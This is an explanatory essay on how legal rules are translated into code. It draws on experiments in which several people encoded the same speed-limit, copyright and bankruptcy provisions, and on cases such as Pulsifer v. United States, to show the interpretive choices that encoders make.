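# Interpretive Choices Made When Rules Are Turned into Code

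## What it takes to turn a rule into code

Governments and companies use software to apply written rules. A tax office's program calculates what a household owes, an airline's program determines who gets a refund, and a welfare agency's *eligibility system* determines, or helps determine, who receives a public benefit and how much. Someone first has to rewrite each rule from ordinary language into instructions a computer can execute, a step called *encoding*.

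Rules written in ordinary language can leave open questions that a programmer has to settle. When the text supports more than one answer, the programmer makes an *interpretive choice*, a decision between defensible readings of a rule so that the code can run. Most such choices are small, and people often make them without noticing. Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the Code*, an introduction to the subject for the OECD (the intergovernmental economic organisation), repeat an example from Matthew Waddington, who drafts legislation in Jersey. New South Wales had a grant for parents of children aged four and a half to eighteen. Any parent understands "four and a half", but half an ordinary year is 182.5 days, so on the most literal count a child born at seven in the morning reaches that age at seven in the evening, 182 days after their fourth birthday. Nobody thinks the grant should depend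 on the hour of birth, but the programmers still needed an exact test, and the text did not provide one.

### From statute to software

Developers often work from wording that differs from what the legislature passed. The statute tends to set out broad requirements, and ministers or agencies add more of the detail in regulations made under it. Agencies also issue *guidance*, which explains how to apply the law and is usually less binding than the law itself. Analysts turn all this into business requirements, a list of what the software has to do, and developers write code from that list.

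In 2018, a New Zealand government team mapped who works at each stage in the Service Innovation Lab's *Better Rules for Government Discovery Report*. Policy analysts and drafters write the legislation. Rules analysts and lawyers restate it in what the team called "rules speak", interpreting it according to the priorities of their own organisation and answering only to that organisation. Software developers then turn the rules speak into code. Each group has its own vocabulary and manuals and mostly keeps them to itself, so each translates the previous group's work without having helped to produce it. Amendments go through the same stages. On the team's diagram, a "Change A" to the policy becomes A1, then A2, then A3, which is the version that runs. The map is a simplification, drawn in a three-week exercise by people who wanted to change the system, but it explains why choices are hard to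 trace. The legal scholar Danielle Citron has argued that programmers end up making policy. Sometimes they do, but at other times a developer who types "30" for a month is copying a line of guidance, and someone two stages earlier made the choice.

### One small rule

An invented rule shows how much there is to settle. Suppose a legislature passes this sentence and nothing else:

> A person who lives with a child and has been out of work for a month may receive help if their income is below 1,000.

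In pseudocode, an informal notation halfway between English and a programming language, a developer might write:

```
for each applicant:
    if nights_per_week_with_child >= 4
    and days_since_last_job >= 30
    and monthly_income_before_tax < 1000
    then pay(applicant)
```

The developer chose the four nights, the 30 days and the words "before tax", although the result looks like a plain transcription. Another developer could defend a different choice for each.

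| Words in the rule | The code above | Another defensible encoding |
|---|---|---|
| lives with | at least four nights a week under one roof | regular overnight stays, however many |
| a month | 30 days | any full calendar month |
| income | monthly, before tax | monthly, after tax |
| may | pay everyone who passes | send everyone who passes to an official, who decides |
| below | compare the exact amount with 1,000 | round to a whole number first, so that 999.60 becomes 1,000 and fails |

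The table is incomplete. The sentence gives no upper age limit for a child and no period for the 1,000, which could be a yearly figure. It is also unclear whether one odd shift in the middle of the month restarts the time count.

The openings are of three kinds. *Ambiguity* means that the text has two or more distinct readings: "their income" could be the applicant's alone, or the applicant's and the child's together. *Vagueness* means that the text has one meaning but its boundary is unclear. The general meaning of "lives with" is clear, but a child who stays three nights a week is a hard case. Lawyers' standard example of vagueness is "reasonable". *Discretion* is power the law gives an official to decide a case on its circumstances, usually with the word "may", though here "may" might mean only that such people are entitled to claim. Ma and Wilson (2021) add in *The Legislative Recipe*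 that uncertainty arising from sentence structure is often accidental, whereas uncertainty in the meaning of words is often deliberate. If that is right, a developer who picks one sense of "their" is probably correcting an accident, while one who replaces "reasonable" with a number may be removing vagueness the drafter intended.

A written rule can stay open when a program can't. Diver, in *The impact of code-driven legal technologies*, attributes this difference to when interpretation happens. People interpret a written rule when they apply it to a particular case, whereas self-executing code takes effect without anyone having to interpret it first. A drafter can therefore write "lives with" and leave borderline cases to officials and, if necessary, a tribunal. The question never comes up for the many applicants who live with their child seven nights a week. The developer has to supply the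 test before the first applicant arrives, unless the program stops for an official to decide or gives the applicant a box to tick. Even then, the developer has decided who answers, and an applicant who ticks "yes, I live with a child" is interpreting the law too.

A hypothetical applicant, Mara, worked her last shift on 31 January and applies on 1 March in a non-leap year. A small pension pays her 1,040 a month before tax and 940 after. Her son sleeps at her flat three nights a week and at his father's the other four. She fails every condition in the code above, which counts her son's three nights, the 29 days since her last shift and her pre-tax income of 1,040. She meets every condition under the encodings in the right-hand column, because her son stays regularly, she was out of work for the whole of February, and she takes home 940.

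She is refused unless all three of those readings favor her. Two options for each of the five phrases make 32 possible programs. Of these, 28 refuse her, two pay her and two send her to an official. A lawyer could defend any of the 32 on the basis of this sentence alone.

In real law, definitions, neighbouring sections and court decisions usually reduce the number of ways a rule can be read. Layman Allen, an American who argued from the 1950s for using symbolic logic to draft statutes, found eight possible readings of one section on when a seller may cancel a sale. Ma and Wilson recount that courts tend to adopt just one of the eight, because other parts of the same statute support it. A developer who has only that section can't tell which reading the courts favour.

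### Bugs, misreadings and choices

Software that applies a rule can go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with interpretation. One is a *bug*, where the code does not do what its author meant, as when a developer types `< 100` instead of `< 1000`. Another is a *misreading*, where the code may do what its author meant, but no defensible reading of the rule's words supports it. For example, if an analyst takes "lives with a child" to mean "is the parent of a child", a grandmother raising her grandson gets nothing, and a father who has not seen his daughter in years passes the test. The 30-day month is neither a bug nor a misreading, because it works as intended and the text allows it.

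The distinction matters because people find the three in different ways. Authors can catch their own bugs by running test cases and comparing the results with what they expected. Those tests don't catch a misreading, because the expectation is itself mistaken, so somebody else has to compare the code with the text. Even that check can miss an interpretive choice, because a reviewer who compares "30 days" with "a month" will find that it fits. Noticing the choice requires thinking of the other reading or coming across a case like Mara's.

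Whether a reading counts as a misreading or a choice can also change. If a court rules that "month" in this Act means a calendar month, every program that treats a month as 30 days becomes a misreading, even though its code hasn't changed. Lawyers also disagree about which readings are defensible, so they will sometimes disagree about whether a program contains an error.

### Encoding law since the 1980s

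The best-known early attempt to turn legislation into code came from Imperial College London. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the translation of much of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog, a language whose programs consist of statements of the form "A if B and C". Fariba Sadri, then a student, did the translation in July and August 1983 with no expert legal help. She covered about 50 of the Act's 73 pages, and the team put the complete version at about 500 rules. They picked this Act partly because it was so new that no case law had yet complicated it.

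The Act's text answered some of the boundary questions. A person born in the United Kingdom "after commencement" can be a citizen by birth, and the Act defines that phrase to include the day of commencement itself. But the Act doesn't say when a foundling becomes a citizen, only that a newborn found abandoned in the country counts, unless someone shows otherwise, as born there to a qualifying parent. The team's reasoning pointed to the day of birth, but they used the day of discovery because it was easier to obtain than a foundling's exact birthday, which nobody knows. Unlike most encoders, they recorded their choice, calling the date a reasonable approximation and noting that the rule would be easy to change.

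For vague phrases such as "good character", they had the program assume the condition was met and include it in the answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character". Where the Act gave the Secretary of State discretion, they wrote an extra rule that applied only if the Secretary of State decided it should. Later sections repeatedly forced them to revise earlier rules. For instance, an illegitimate child can become legitimate when the parents marry, so "x is a parent of y" had to become "x is a parent of y on date z" wherever it appeared.

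Sergot and colleagues reported that they found less imprecision than they had expected and usually had little difficulty identifying the intended meaning. This finding deserves some caution, because they worked without a legal expert or decided cases, and so nobody argued for other readings.

That same year, Philip Leith, who had moved from computer science to a law school, replied in *The Computer Journal* that the team had "a muddled view of the legal process". Leith (2010) repeated the objection in a memoir of the period, *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System*, arguing that the people building such systems assumed the law had a core of settled meaning that they could find and formalise. The barristers he and John Morison interviewed described the law differently. One who handled licensing cases said that earlier courts had defined every word of the statute, and that clients paid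 heavily to argue over tiny points. Leith holds that a legal position develops in response to an opposing one, and he mocks the idea of two litigants waving rival printouts at a judge.

Leith was a party to this quarrel (an examiner had sent back his thesis for dismissing logic programming too quickly), and part of his criticism doesn't apply to the Imperial team, who had expressly disclaimed any attempt to simulate legal reasoning. They wanted to apply rules mechanically to individual cases, and an agency with a million claims has to do something similar with or without a computer. But the rival printouts are a fair description of Mara's two programs. The objection seems right against anyone who presents a program as *the* law, but much weaker against someone who presents it as one reading, open to challenge.

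By 2000, on Leith's account, most researchers had given up the term "legal expert system". The idea later returned as *rules as code*, a movement to publish or draft laws and policies in a form computers can execute, although Diver finds no settled consensus on what it covers. Mohun and Roberts credit the name to the New Zealand team behind the 2018 report. That team had brought together drafters, policy staff, tax officials and one borrowed software developer for three weeks, and tried its method on two existing statutes, on property-tax rebates and on holidays. France had its own effort to "transformer la loi en code informatique" (turn the law into computer code), and the French language Catala, designed for encoding statutes, belongs to the same revival. OECD OPSI, the OECD's public-sector innovation unit, noted that the New South Wales government in Australia had produced a digital version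 of its Community Gaming Regulation. The 2020 OECD report gathered these projects, and its authors knew of no government that had adopted the approach on a large scale at that point.

Most of this work has been *encoding after the fact*, turning a rule that already exists into code. The Service Innovation Lab team found this hard when the legislation hadn't been written with code in mind, and recommended *co-drafting*, in which the legal text and its coded version are written together so that each can correct the other. If a developer working with the drafter of Mara's rule had asked which kind of month was meant, the drafter could have put "30 days" in the bill, and no later encoder would have had to choose. Mohun and Roberts more modestly want policy makers to see ambiguity and decide whether to keep it, as the drafter might well do with "lives with". Co-drafting does not help with existing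 statutes. Researchers writing for the New Zealand Law Foundation also argue that Parliament should not go as far as enacting the code itself, because doing so would undermine the role of the courts and give too much power to the executive.

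## What happens when several people encode the same rule

The 32 programs for Mara's rule are the possible combinations of options. Real developers share training and habits, so perhaps all of them would have typed 30 days. To find out, several people have to encode the same text separately, and someone has to compare the results. An agency that needs one program has little reason to pay for several, so the evidence comes mostly from small experiments by researchers.

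### One drive, 52 programs

In 2013 Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti presented an experiment called *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* at a Stanford conference on robots and the law. They chose a speed limit, one of the rules least likely to raise questions of interpretation, because a car is either over the posted number or not. Speeding is also a strict-liability offence, meaning that the driver's intentions don't affect guilt, so a program doesn't have to assess them.

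The researchers paired speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, recorded over an hour-long drive, with a dataset of speed limits. They gave both to 52 programmers. Working independently, each wrote a program to count the violations and issue mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. One group was told to implement "the letter of the law". Others worked from a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy, and the researchers also went through it aloud with one group.

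*Strict-ish liability?*, a post about the experiment on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, reports that for the same hour of driving, the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit.

Much of that range can come from deciding what counts as a single offence. In an invented example, the sensor takes a reading every second and the limit is 55 miles an hour. The car does 58 for ninety seconds, slows to 54 for five, then does 58 for another thirty. A program that tickets every reading above the limit issues 120 tickets. A program that treats each continuous stretch as one offence issues two, or one if it ignores dips shorter than ten seconds. Legislators never had to settle this, because an officer with a speed gun takes a reading, stops the car and writes a ticket. The researchers pointed out that legislators hadn't had automated enforcement in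 mind, and asked whether a longer stretch of speeding should count as a more serious offence.

Tolerating small excesses also changes the count, but that is a decision about enforcement, since nobody can defend "60" as a reading of "55". Police officers usually use their discretion to let drivers go five or ten miles an hour over the limit. The letter-of-the-law group had little room for that, and some of those students found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. There is also a practical reason for leniency. Practical Ethics mentions that the car went over the limit on hills even with the cruise control set exactly to it. The full spread therefore reflects both different readings of the law and different degrees of leniency, and the researchers created some of it by giving the groups different instructions.

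People running a real project would benefit most from knowing how much a specification narrows the spread of results. The researchers wrote that results can vary widely unless the responsible body takes precautions, such as drafting a specification and testing rigorously, which suggests that their specification helped. But neither Ars Technica nor Practical Ethics breaks the tickets down by group, so their accounts don't show how much it helped. A specification also shifts the choice of interpretation to whoever writes it, in this case the researchers.

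When the researchers asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The other said she would agree if she could write in an exception for herself. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) later argued that some inefficiency and indeterminacy in automated enforcement is worth keeping.

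### Three lawyers and a copyright act

Counting tickets compares what programs do, but in late 2020 an Australian research team compared the code itself. The numbers from that experiment are easy to misread.

Three legally trained research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act 1968 over two weeks, working up to seven and a half hours a week. They used a language called Turnip, in which a coder first defines *atoms* and then combines them into if-then rules. An atom is the smallest statement in a rule that can be true or false, such as "the use is for research". In the first week, the assistants worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement: research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and reporting the news. They began the second week with a two-hour meeting in which they drafted a common file of atoms. They then worked alone again on three other sections,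 which set out what copyright consists of, which works it covers and what infringes it.

The team measured similarity by dividing the number of atoms two coders shared by the average number they wrote. If one coder wrote 40 atoms, another wrote 60, and they shared 10, the score would be 10 divided by 50, or 20%. The team scored rules the same way, then tidied the code by hand and scored everything again.

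| Average similarity between coders | Week 1, no agreed atoms | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4.27% | 57.64% |
| Atoms, after tidying | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.85% | 38.72% |

In the first week, three lawyers who already worked together on the same encoding project agreed on only about one atom in 23, or 4% (the top left figure). The team then made the capital letters in atom names uniform, removed words such as "the" and "a", put verbs into the present tense and repaired rules that wouldn't run. These changes raised the proportion of shared atoms to about 40% without anyone changing their view of copyright law, so a good part of the original gap came from how the lawyers had written the rules down.

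Rules score lower than atoms partly because a rule matches only if everything in it matches. If each atom had a 58% chance of matching, independently of the others, a rule containing five atoms would match about 7% of the time. Coders can also structure the same logic differently. For example, "If A or B, then C" can be written as one rule or two. For a section on renting out works reproduced in sound recordings, which doesn't cover computer programs, one coder wrote "not a computer program" into a single rule. Another wrote three rules, using an exception and a statement that the exception takes priority. Both versions exclude computer programs, but a comparison of the text treats them as different.

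Some of the differences did concern the law. The Act lists five matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard when judging whether a use for research or study is fair, and one of the three coders encoded them as plain facts, without the obligation. A program built on that version could not flag a decision-maker's failure to consider one of the five. Another difference is harder to classify. One coder made "research or study" a single atom while a colleague split it in two, and an Australian court had considered research and study separately. The two encodings give the same answer as long as whoever fills in the single atom considers both research and study.

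A high score can also be misleading. The coders marked vague phrases with an asterisk to show that a person would have to interpret them. Two coders could use the same atom for "sufficient acknowledgment of the work", and so score a perfect match on it, but have quite different views of what is sufficient.

The jump from 4% to 58% is good evidence that a two-hour meeting gets people using the same vocabulary, but weak evidence about whether they then read the law alike. Even the conclusion about vocabulary needs some caution, because with three participants, one unusual coder moves every average. The team changed the sections between the weeks so that growing familiarity with the text couldn't explain the improvement, but the second week's sections may have been easier to name consistently. They include lists of acts, such as publishing a work or performing it in public, and there aren't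 many ways to write those down.

A more informative test would run all three encodings on the same disputes and count how often their answers differ. The team did only preliminary testing against decided cases. It treated whether the code matched the courts' reading as a separate question, with its own six-step procedure.

### Fifteen tools for one bankruptcy provision

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) compared the encoders' results and recorded how they reached them. They collected more than 100 hours of screen captures from 15 teams, along with audio, messages and a copy of the code every thirty seconds. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists, and the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student. The computer scientists were advanced undergraduates or recent graduates with some industry experience, and the law students were in their second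 or third year and had done professional legal work. Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that asks a member of the public questions and predicts whether the provision applies to them.

The provision comes from section 523(a) of the US Bankruptcy Code. Bankruptcy normally releases people from their debts, and this section lists debts that survive it. The extract covered three:

- debts arising from fraud, embezzlement or larceny
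- domestic support, such as child support and alimony
- money owed for educational benefits, unless keeping the debt alive "would impose an undue hardship on the debtor and the debtor's dependents"

Courts agree that the rules apply to each debt separately. Suppose a debtor owes medical bills, child support and a student loan. Bankruptcy can discharge the medical bills but not the child support, and it can discharge the loan only if repaying it would cause hardship. A correct tool has to ask about every listed kind of debt and advise on each one the person has.

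Only two of the 15 tools did so, one from a computer-science pair and one from a mixed team. Several teams concluded that a debtor could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan or enrolling in a course. A member of one pair said of this reading, "Which doesn't seem right, but that seems like what it's saying." Other teams decided that anyone who had ever paid child support couldn't file for bankruptcy at all, so their tools stopped there without covering student loans. These are misreadings in the sense used above, since no court supports them, and they occurred in the part of the provision that a lawyer would call clear.

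The law students generally understood the structure, which makes the mixed teams' record of one correct tool out of six the more surprising result. The code did not reflect what they knew. Most gave their partner an outline or flowchart, but these often failed to specify what should happen to someone with several debts. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a fraud debt. The computer scientists treated these documents as final, sometimes ignoring their partner's later spoken corrections. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. When one law student noticed the tool jumping to the wrong question, the computer scientist replied that any problem lay in the outline, and the team left the tool unchanged.

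"Undue hardship" is the part of the extract that is truly open to interpretation, and courts use two competing tests for it. Most federal circuits follow the Brunner test, which requires debtors to prove that they can't maintain a "minimal" standard of living while repaying, that this will probably last for much of the repayment period, and that they have made good-faith efforts to repay. Courts in the First and Eighth Circuits use the more lenient totality-of-the-circumstances test, which allows them to consider any other relevant fact. Every mixed team recognised that the phrase was ambiguous, but none of the computer-science teams did.

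| What the tool did with "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the phrase and left the user to interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Dropped the exception, so that every student debt survives | 1 | 0 |
| Made the courts' tests more precise and stricter | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

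The six tools that repeated the phrase stayed closest to the statute in one sense, but they left people with debts and probably no lawyer to answer a question on which federal judges disagree. The teams did not repeat the phrase out of respect for the statute's open wording. Three computer-science teams had found the Brunner test while searching online, but they set it aside and used the statute's words.

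The five stricter tools came from people who knew more about the law. The law students thought software needs sharp categories, so they looked for wording that would produce them. Several replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line. Another team asked whether the user would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities", although judges have allowed debtors small comforts such as a pet or a television. Half of the mixed teams used the Brunner test alone, which is defensible in most of the United States because judges there have to apply it. The poverty line is much harder to defend, because many courts have released debtors who lived above it.

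Escher and colleagues leave open whether encoders in general lean towards harshness, and five teams working on one phrase can't settle it. But such a lean is plausible for any rule that grants relief on a broad standard. An encoder who wants a number will look for one that officials already publish, and a published threshold such as the poverty line is likely to leave out some of the people a judge would have helped.

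After the task, the researchers asked participants whether court clerks without legal training could use the tool and record its output as the official outcome of cases. Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists (79%) said yes. None of the six law students did, although four were willing to put the tool on a public advice website. The two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners both said no, and one of them belonged to the mixed team with the correct tool.

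### A more reliable result

Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) were more positive, concluding in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* that legal coding is reliable. Fourteen people each encoded seven extracts from the Italian criminal and private-law codes, in a logic closely related to the one behind Turnip. They took about four seconds per character on average, or roughly two hours a page. The researchers tested the encoded rules on short scenarios and found an average error rate of 6%. Most corrections took almost no time.

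Part of the contrast with the bankruptcy tools comes from who took part. Cristani and colleagues recruited 30 people, 23 of them jurists, taught them the logic in a workshop and set them a trial task. Only the 14 who encoded accurately went on. The 6% therefore describes people who had already shown they could encode accurately. An agency hiring encoders might fairly screen candidates the same way, but it should expect about half of them to fail. Legal expertise doesn't seem to have separated those who passed from those who failed, as six of the 14 rated their own knowledge of every text at 30% or lower.

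The participants also exchanged their code, gave each other feedback and made corrections before scoring. This is sensible practice, but it probably removed many of the differences that the copyright experiment was designed to count. The variation the researchers report is mostly in speed, which ranged from 1.8 to 5.91 seconds per character. They don't report how often two people encoded the same article differently.

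An error in this experiment also means something slightly different from an error in the bankruptcy tools. In Cristani and colleagues' method, the coder decides a scenario, the software computes an outcome for it from the encoded rules, and a mismatch indicates a problem. Like any test that people run on their own code, this catches bugs but not misreadings. The same people encoded the laws and the scenarios, and the researchers expect a higher error rate if different people did each.

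Their worked example shows that a coder can interpret the law while describing the facts. Italian law punishes homicide with at least 21 years in prison, and with life if the killer used poison or acted with premeditation. In the scenario, Mario uses arsenic to poison his brother Alberto, who has mistreated him for years. As part of the description of the facts, the coder wrote a rule under which buying arsenic and poisoning Alberto amount to premeditation, so the software found premeditation. Defence counsel would want to know when Mario bought the arsenic and what he meant to do with it at the time. The poison alone would bring a life sentence here, but in a case without poison the sentence would depend on a rule like this one.

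The experiment does support the narrower claim that people can produce code that behaves as they expect if they have training, common conventions and a round of mutual correction. The workshop's guidelines also addressed the kind of difference that had kept the Australian scores low, for example by requiring a phrase like "divorced spouse" to become one atom rather than two. For larger projects, the researchers recommend a glossary of standard terms, similar to the file the Australian coders drew up in their meeting.

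### Seeing another version

Encoders in these experiments were most likely to discover a choice or a mistake when someone showed them another version. Individual speed-limit programmers may have thought hard about readings and stretches, but only the researchers, who could compare all 52 programs, could see how much the results depended on them. The only computer-science team with a correct bankruptcy tool arrived at it through a disagreement. One partner thought that the three kinds of debt depended on each other. The other looked up the citation, found an explanation from a consumer-law nonprofit and persuaded the first that they did not. Pairs who divided the legal research never disagreed about what the words meant, because each partner accepted what the other reported.

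This suggests a fairly easy precaution: two people encode the rule separately and compare their versions before settling on one. But the comparison can miss a serious ambiguity if both people handle it the same way. The six tools that repeated "undue hardship" all agree, although American courts read the phrase in two ways, so someone who compared only those six would conclude that the text was clear. People with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so the second encoder should probably come from the other profession. The experience of the bankruptcy teams suggests that this person also has to stay for the testing.

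Most of the participants were students or research assistants who spent hours or days on a short extract, with no client to consult and nobody depending on the result. These conditions matter a great deal for the error rates. Escher and colleagues compare their set-up to hackathons and small nonprofit projects, and they warn against applying the results to well-funded companies such as the maker of TurboTax, a tax-preparation program refined over decades. A few more days and a proper test plan would probably have caught the error in a tool that rejects everyone who has ever paid child support.

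The finding that even simple rules leave choices open depends much less on who took part. A developer with twenty years' experience would also have to decide whether 120 readings over the limit make 120 offences, because the speed limit doesn't specify how to count them. Professionals can ask someone, though, and their agency's guidance may already have settled the point. In that case, all the agency's developers would count offences the same way, and comparing their programs wouldn't reveal that the rule had left a choice open.

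## Choosing the source text and its logical structure

A team encoding a rule first chooses what to encode: the statute, the regulations under it, the agency's guidance, court decisions, or the behaviour of the software the agency already runs. It then breaks the text into atoms, the smallest logical units, and decides how they fit together. Both steps involve interpretive choices, even when every word in the rule is clear.

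### Which text to encode

The statute has the most authority, and anyone can look up the sentence behind a line of code. But a statute may not work as written. In *Tax Law and Flexible Formalizations*, Sarah Lawsky (2024) gives an example from 2017, when the US Congress created a tax credit for 2018 to 2025. In some circumstances, the credit depended on a person earning less than the "exemption amount", which another section defined. The same law set that amount at zero for those years, so nobody in those circumstances could have qualified. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) fixed the mistake, but a developer working from the statute alone would have reproduced it.

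Agencies settle many such problems in notices and forms, which are also the easiest texts to encode. A tax form already lists the numbers to enter and the calculations to perform. But Lawsky points out that nothing in the forms or their instructions shows that an error or ambiguity ever existed. A developer who encodes the form therefore adopts the agency's choice without knowing that the agency made one. Guidance also goes out of date. If the legislature raised the income limit in Mara's rule from 1,000 to 1,100, her pre-tax income of 1,040 would be under the new limit, but a developer using last year's manual would still enter 1,000, and the program would refuse her.

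Regulations supply details that the statute leaves out, but they also contain mistakes. In *Turning Tax Law into Computer Code*, Merigoux (2022) describes encoding French housing benefits from 106 pages of legal texts that his team had to collect. An executive order gave one figure as €459 instead of €59.47 and left out a table of parameters. The team reported both errors, and the government corrected them in July 2022.

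Court decisions are weighty evidence of what words mean, but courts disagree, and a definition from one area of law may not fit another. Two of the bankruptcy teams had borrowed a definition of "undue hardship" from disability law. Courts borrow definitions too. US bankruptcy law lets debtors protect part of the value of a "residence", and many courts read that word to mean "homestead" as defined by the debtor's state, which often covers only a primary residence. In the case behind the Second Circuit's *In re Maresca*, the bankruptcy court rejected that approach and counted a property because the debtor's son used it as a residence. An encoder who reuses a "homestead" module from a state-law project for "residence" takes a side in this dispute, probably without knowing it exists.

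Copying the existing system avoids sudden changes for claimants, and old software may be the only complete description of current practice. Merigoux lists 6.9 million lines of COBOL, a language from around 1960, at France's family-benefits fund. But a copy also preserves old bugs and choices. In a small example from the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (2023), a team encoded a US tax section in Logical English, a restricted English that computers can run. The statute allows two interpretations of a cap, and the team adopted the one used in an earlier Catala version. Someone who later found that the two programs agreed might take that as confirmation of the interpretation.

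The safest order is probably to start from the statute and turn to other texts only where it leaves a gap, because the team then at least learns where the gaps are.

### How small to make the atoms

There is no standard method for breaking up a legal text. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (2020) reports that "no silver bullet has emerged" after more than a century of attempts. Layman Allen called the process "pulverizing", and in his 1957 article, *Symbolic Logic*, he left the drafter to decide by intuition when to stop.

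Large atoms keep the code short by leaving some questions for the user to answer. For example, the main US income tax form has a line for gains on capital assets, but the taxpayer has to work out from the instructions what a capital asset is. Smaller atoms expose more of the logic, including gaps. Allen showed this with a proposal by the criminal-law scholar Jerome Hall to replace the traditional English test for insanity. Hall's opening sentence excused people who, because of mental disease, could neither understand what they were doing nor control their conduct. His next sentence required the jury to decide whether the defendant could understand the physical nature of the act and whether they could realise that it was morally wrong. When Allen gave each of these conditions its own atom, he found nothing connecting the jury's findings to the opening sentence. Hall's wording gave no result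 for a defendant who understood the act but could not see that it was wrong, and a single atom for "insane" would have hidden that gap.

Splitting adds work, because each new atom must be connected to the others. Allen counted twenty possible meanings for a sentence of the form "if P1 and P2, then Q1 and Q2".

### What "and" and "or" connect

Allen compared ambiguous logical structure to arithmetic, where 4 + 3 × 2 could be 10 or 14 if nobody had agreed on an order of operations. A section of the Uniform Sales Act gave an unpaid seller a lien on the goods (a legal claim over them) or a right to keep them until the buyer paid, "while he is in possession of them". If those words also apply to the lien, a seller who hands over the goods loses the lien. Allen thought this reading was more likely, but the grammar also allows the words to apply only to the right to keep the goods.

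The U.S. Supreme Court decided a question of this kind in *Pulsifer v. United States* (2024). Mark Pulsifer had pleaded guilty to distributing methamphetamine and faced at least 15 years in prison. Judges may disregard that minimum if a defendant meets five criteria. One of them, slightly shortened, is that the defendant "does not have" (A) more than 4 criminal history points, (B) a prior 3-point offence, and (C) a prior 2-point violent offence.

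The government read this as a checklist, so that any one of the three rules a defendant out. Pulsifer argued that only the combination of all three does. A truth table lists every combination of true and false with its result, and here are the tables for the two readings side by side:

| A: over 4 points | B: 3-point offence | C: 2-point violent offence | Government: not A and not B and not C | Pulsifer: not (A and B and C) |
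|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | eligible | eligible |
| no | no | yes | barred | eligible |
| no | yes | no | barred | eligible |
| no | yes | yes | barred | eligible |
| yes | no | no | barred | eligible |
| yes | no | yes | barred | eligible |
| yes | yes | no | barred | eligible |
| yes | yes | yes | barred | barred |

The two readings give different results in six of the eight rows. Pulsifer had two 3-point offences (six points in total) but no 2-point violent offence, which puts him in the second-to-last row. The Court sided with the government by six votes to three, and his minimum sentence stood. Until then, four federal appeals courts had used the government's reading and three had used Pulsifer's, so a single nationwide program would have conflicted with some of these courts whichever reading it used. The dissent cited an estimate that about 44% of drug offenders would be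 eligible under the government's reading and 66% under Pulsifer's.

The majority accepted that both readings are grammatical. "Don't drink and drive" forbids a combination, while a hospital that tells patients not to "eat, drink, and smoke" before an operation is forbidding each of them. One of the majority's main arguments was that nobody can be in the row where B and C are true and A is false, because a 3-point offence and a 2-point offence add up to five points. On Pulsifer's reading, condition A would therefore never affect anyone. Pulsifer replied that a very old conviction could be a 3-point offence and still add nothing to the total, but the Court disagreed. A programmer can't settle this from the wording of the provision alone, because it depends on how the sentencing guidelines count points.

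"Or" can be just as troublesome. In a case Allen discusses, a man left money for "charitable or benevolent" purposes that his executors would choose. English law allowed executors to choose only among charities. The House of Lords held that "or" let them choose a purpose that was benevolent but not charitable, so the gift failed.

### Incomplete lists and borrowed definitions

A rule of the form "if P, then Q" may or may not allow Q without P. Allen's eight readings of the section on cancelling a sale come from this uncertainty, because each of the section's three conditions could mean "if" or "only if" (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). Ma and Wilson report that Allen found the same problem with "unless" in a patent statute.

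Programs often treat a set of conditions as exhaustive by accident. An eligibility system typically refuses anyone whom no rule lets in, so the encoded routes become the only ones. Similarly, Australia's Copyright Act names three matters that are relevant to whether a person authorised an infringement, but introduces them with "include", so there may be others. A program that checks only those three treats the list as complete. Encoders can also invent connections between separate items, as the teams that linked three independent debts did.

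When one provision borrows a definition from another, the coder must decide how much of the surrounding text to bring with it. PLLab's *Formalizing the Code* (2018), a set of notes on an article by Lawsky, describes a tax rule about companies buying back their own shares. A buy-back is "substantially disproportionate" if it shrinks a shareholder's stake enough, but a separate limitation excludes shareholders who keep at least half the votes. Someone who goes from 90% to 60% meets the definition but is excluded by the limitation. Another provision borrows the definition, and it is unclear whether the limitation applies there too.

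### When two rules conflict

When two rules conflict, lawyers by convention apply a specific rule over a general one and a later statute over an earlier one. Sometimes they can reconcile the rules instead, for example by reading a duty to pay $10 as a minimum that a payment of $20 also satisfies. Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, reviews an article in which Lawsky examines a conflict that these conventions don't resolve.

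Under section 121 of the US tax code, people who sell their main home can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from their income, or $500,000 for a married couple, if they meet conditions that include two years of ownership and use. Couples who don't meet the joint conditions get the sum of the limits each spouse would have had if single. Another subsection reduces the limit proportionately for people who don't meet the conditions because they sold for certain reasons, such as a new job. It is unclear whether this reduction applies to each spouse's limit or to the joint $500,000.

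Suppose Ana has lived in the house for two years and Ben for one, and they sell because Ben's job moves. Reducing their limits separately gives Ana $250,000 and Ben $125,000, or $375,000 together. Halving the joint limit because Ben lived there for only one year gives $250,000. Congress enacted the whole section at once and at one level of generality, so a programmer can't choose between these readings by preferring the later rule or the more specific one. The IRS's worksheets use the separate limits. That usually favours taxpayers, so few people have standing to challenge it in court.

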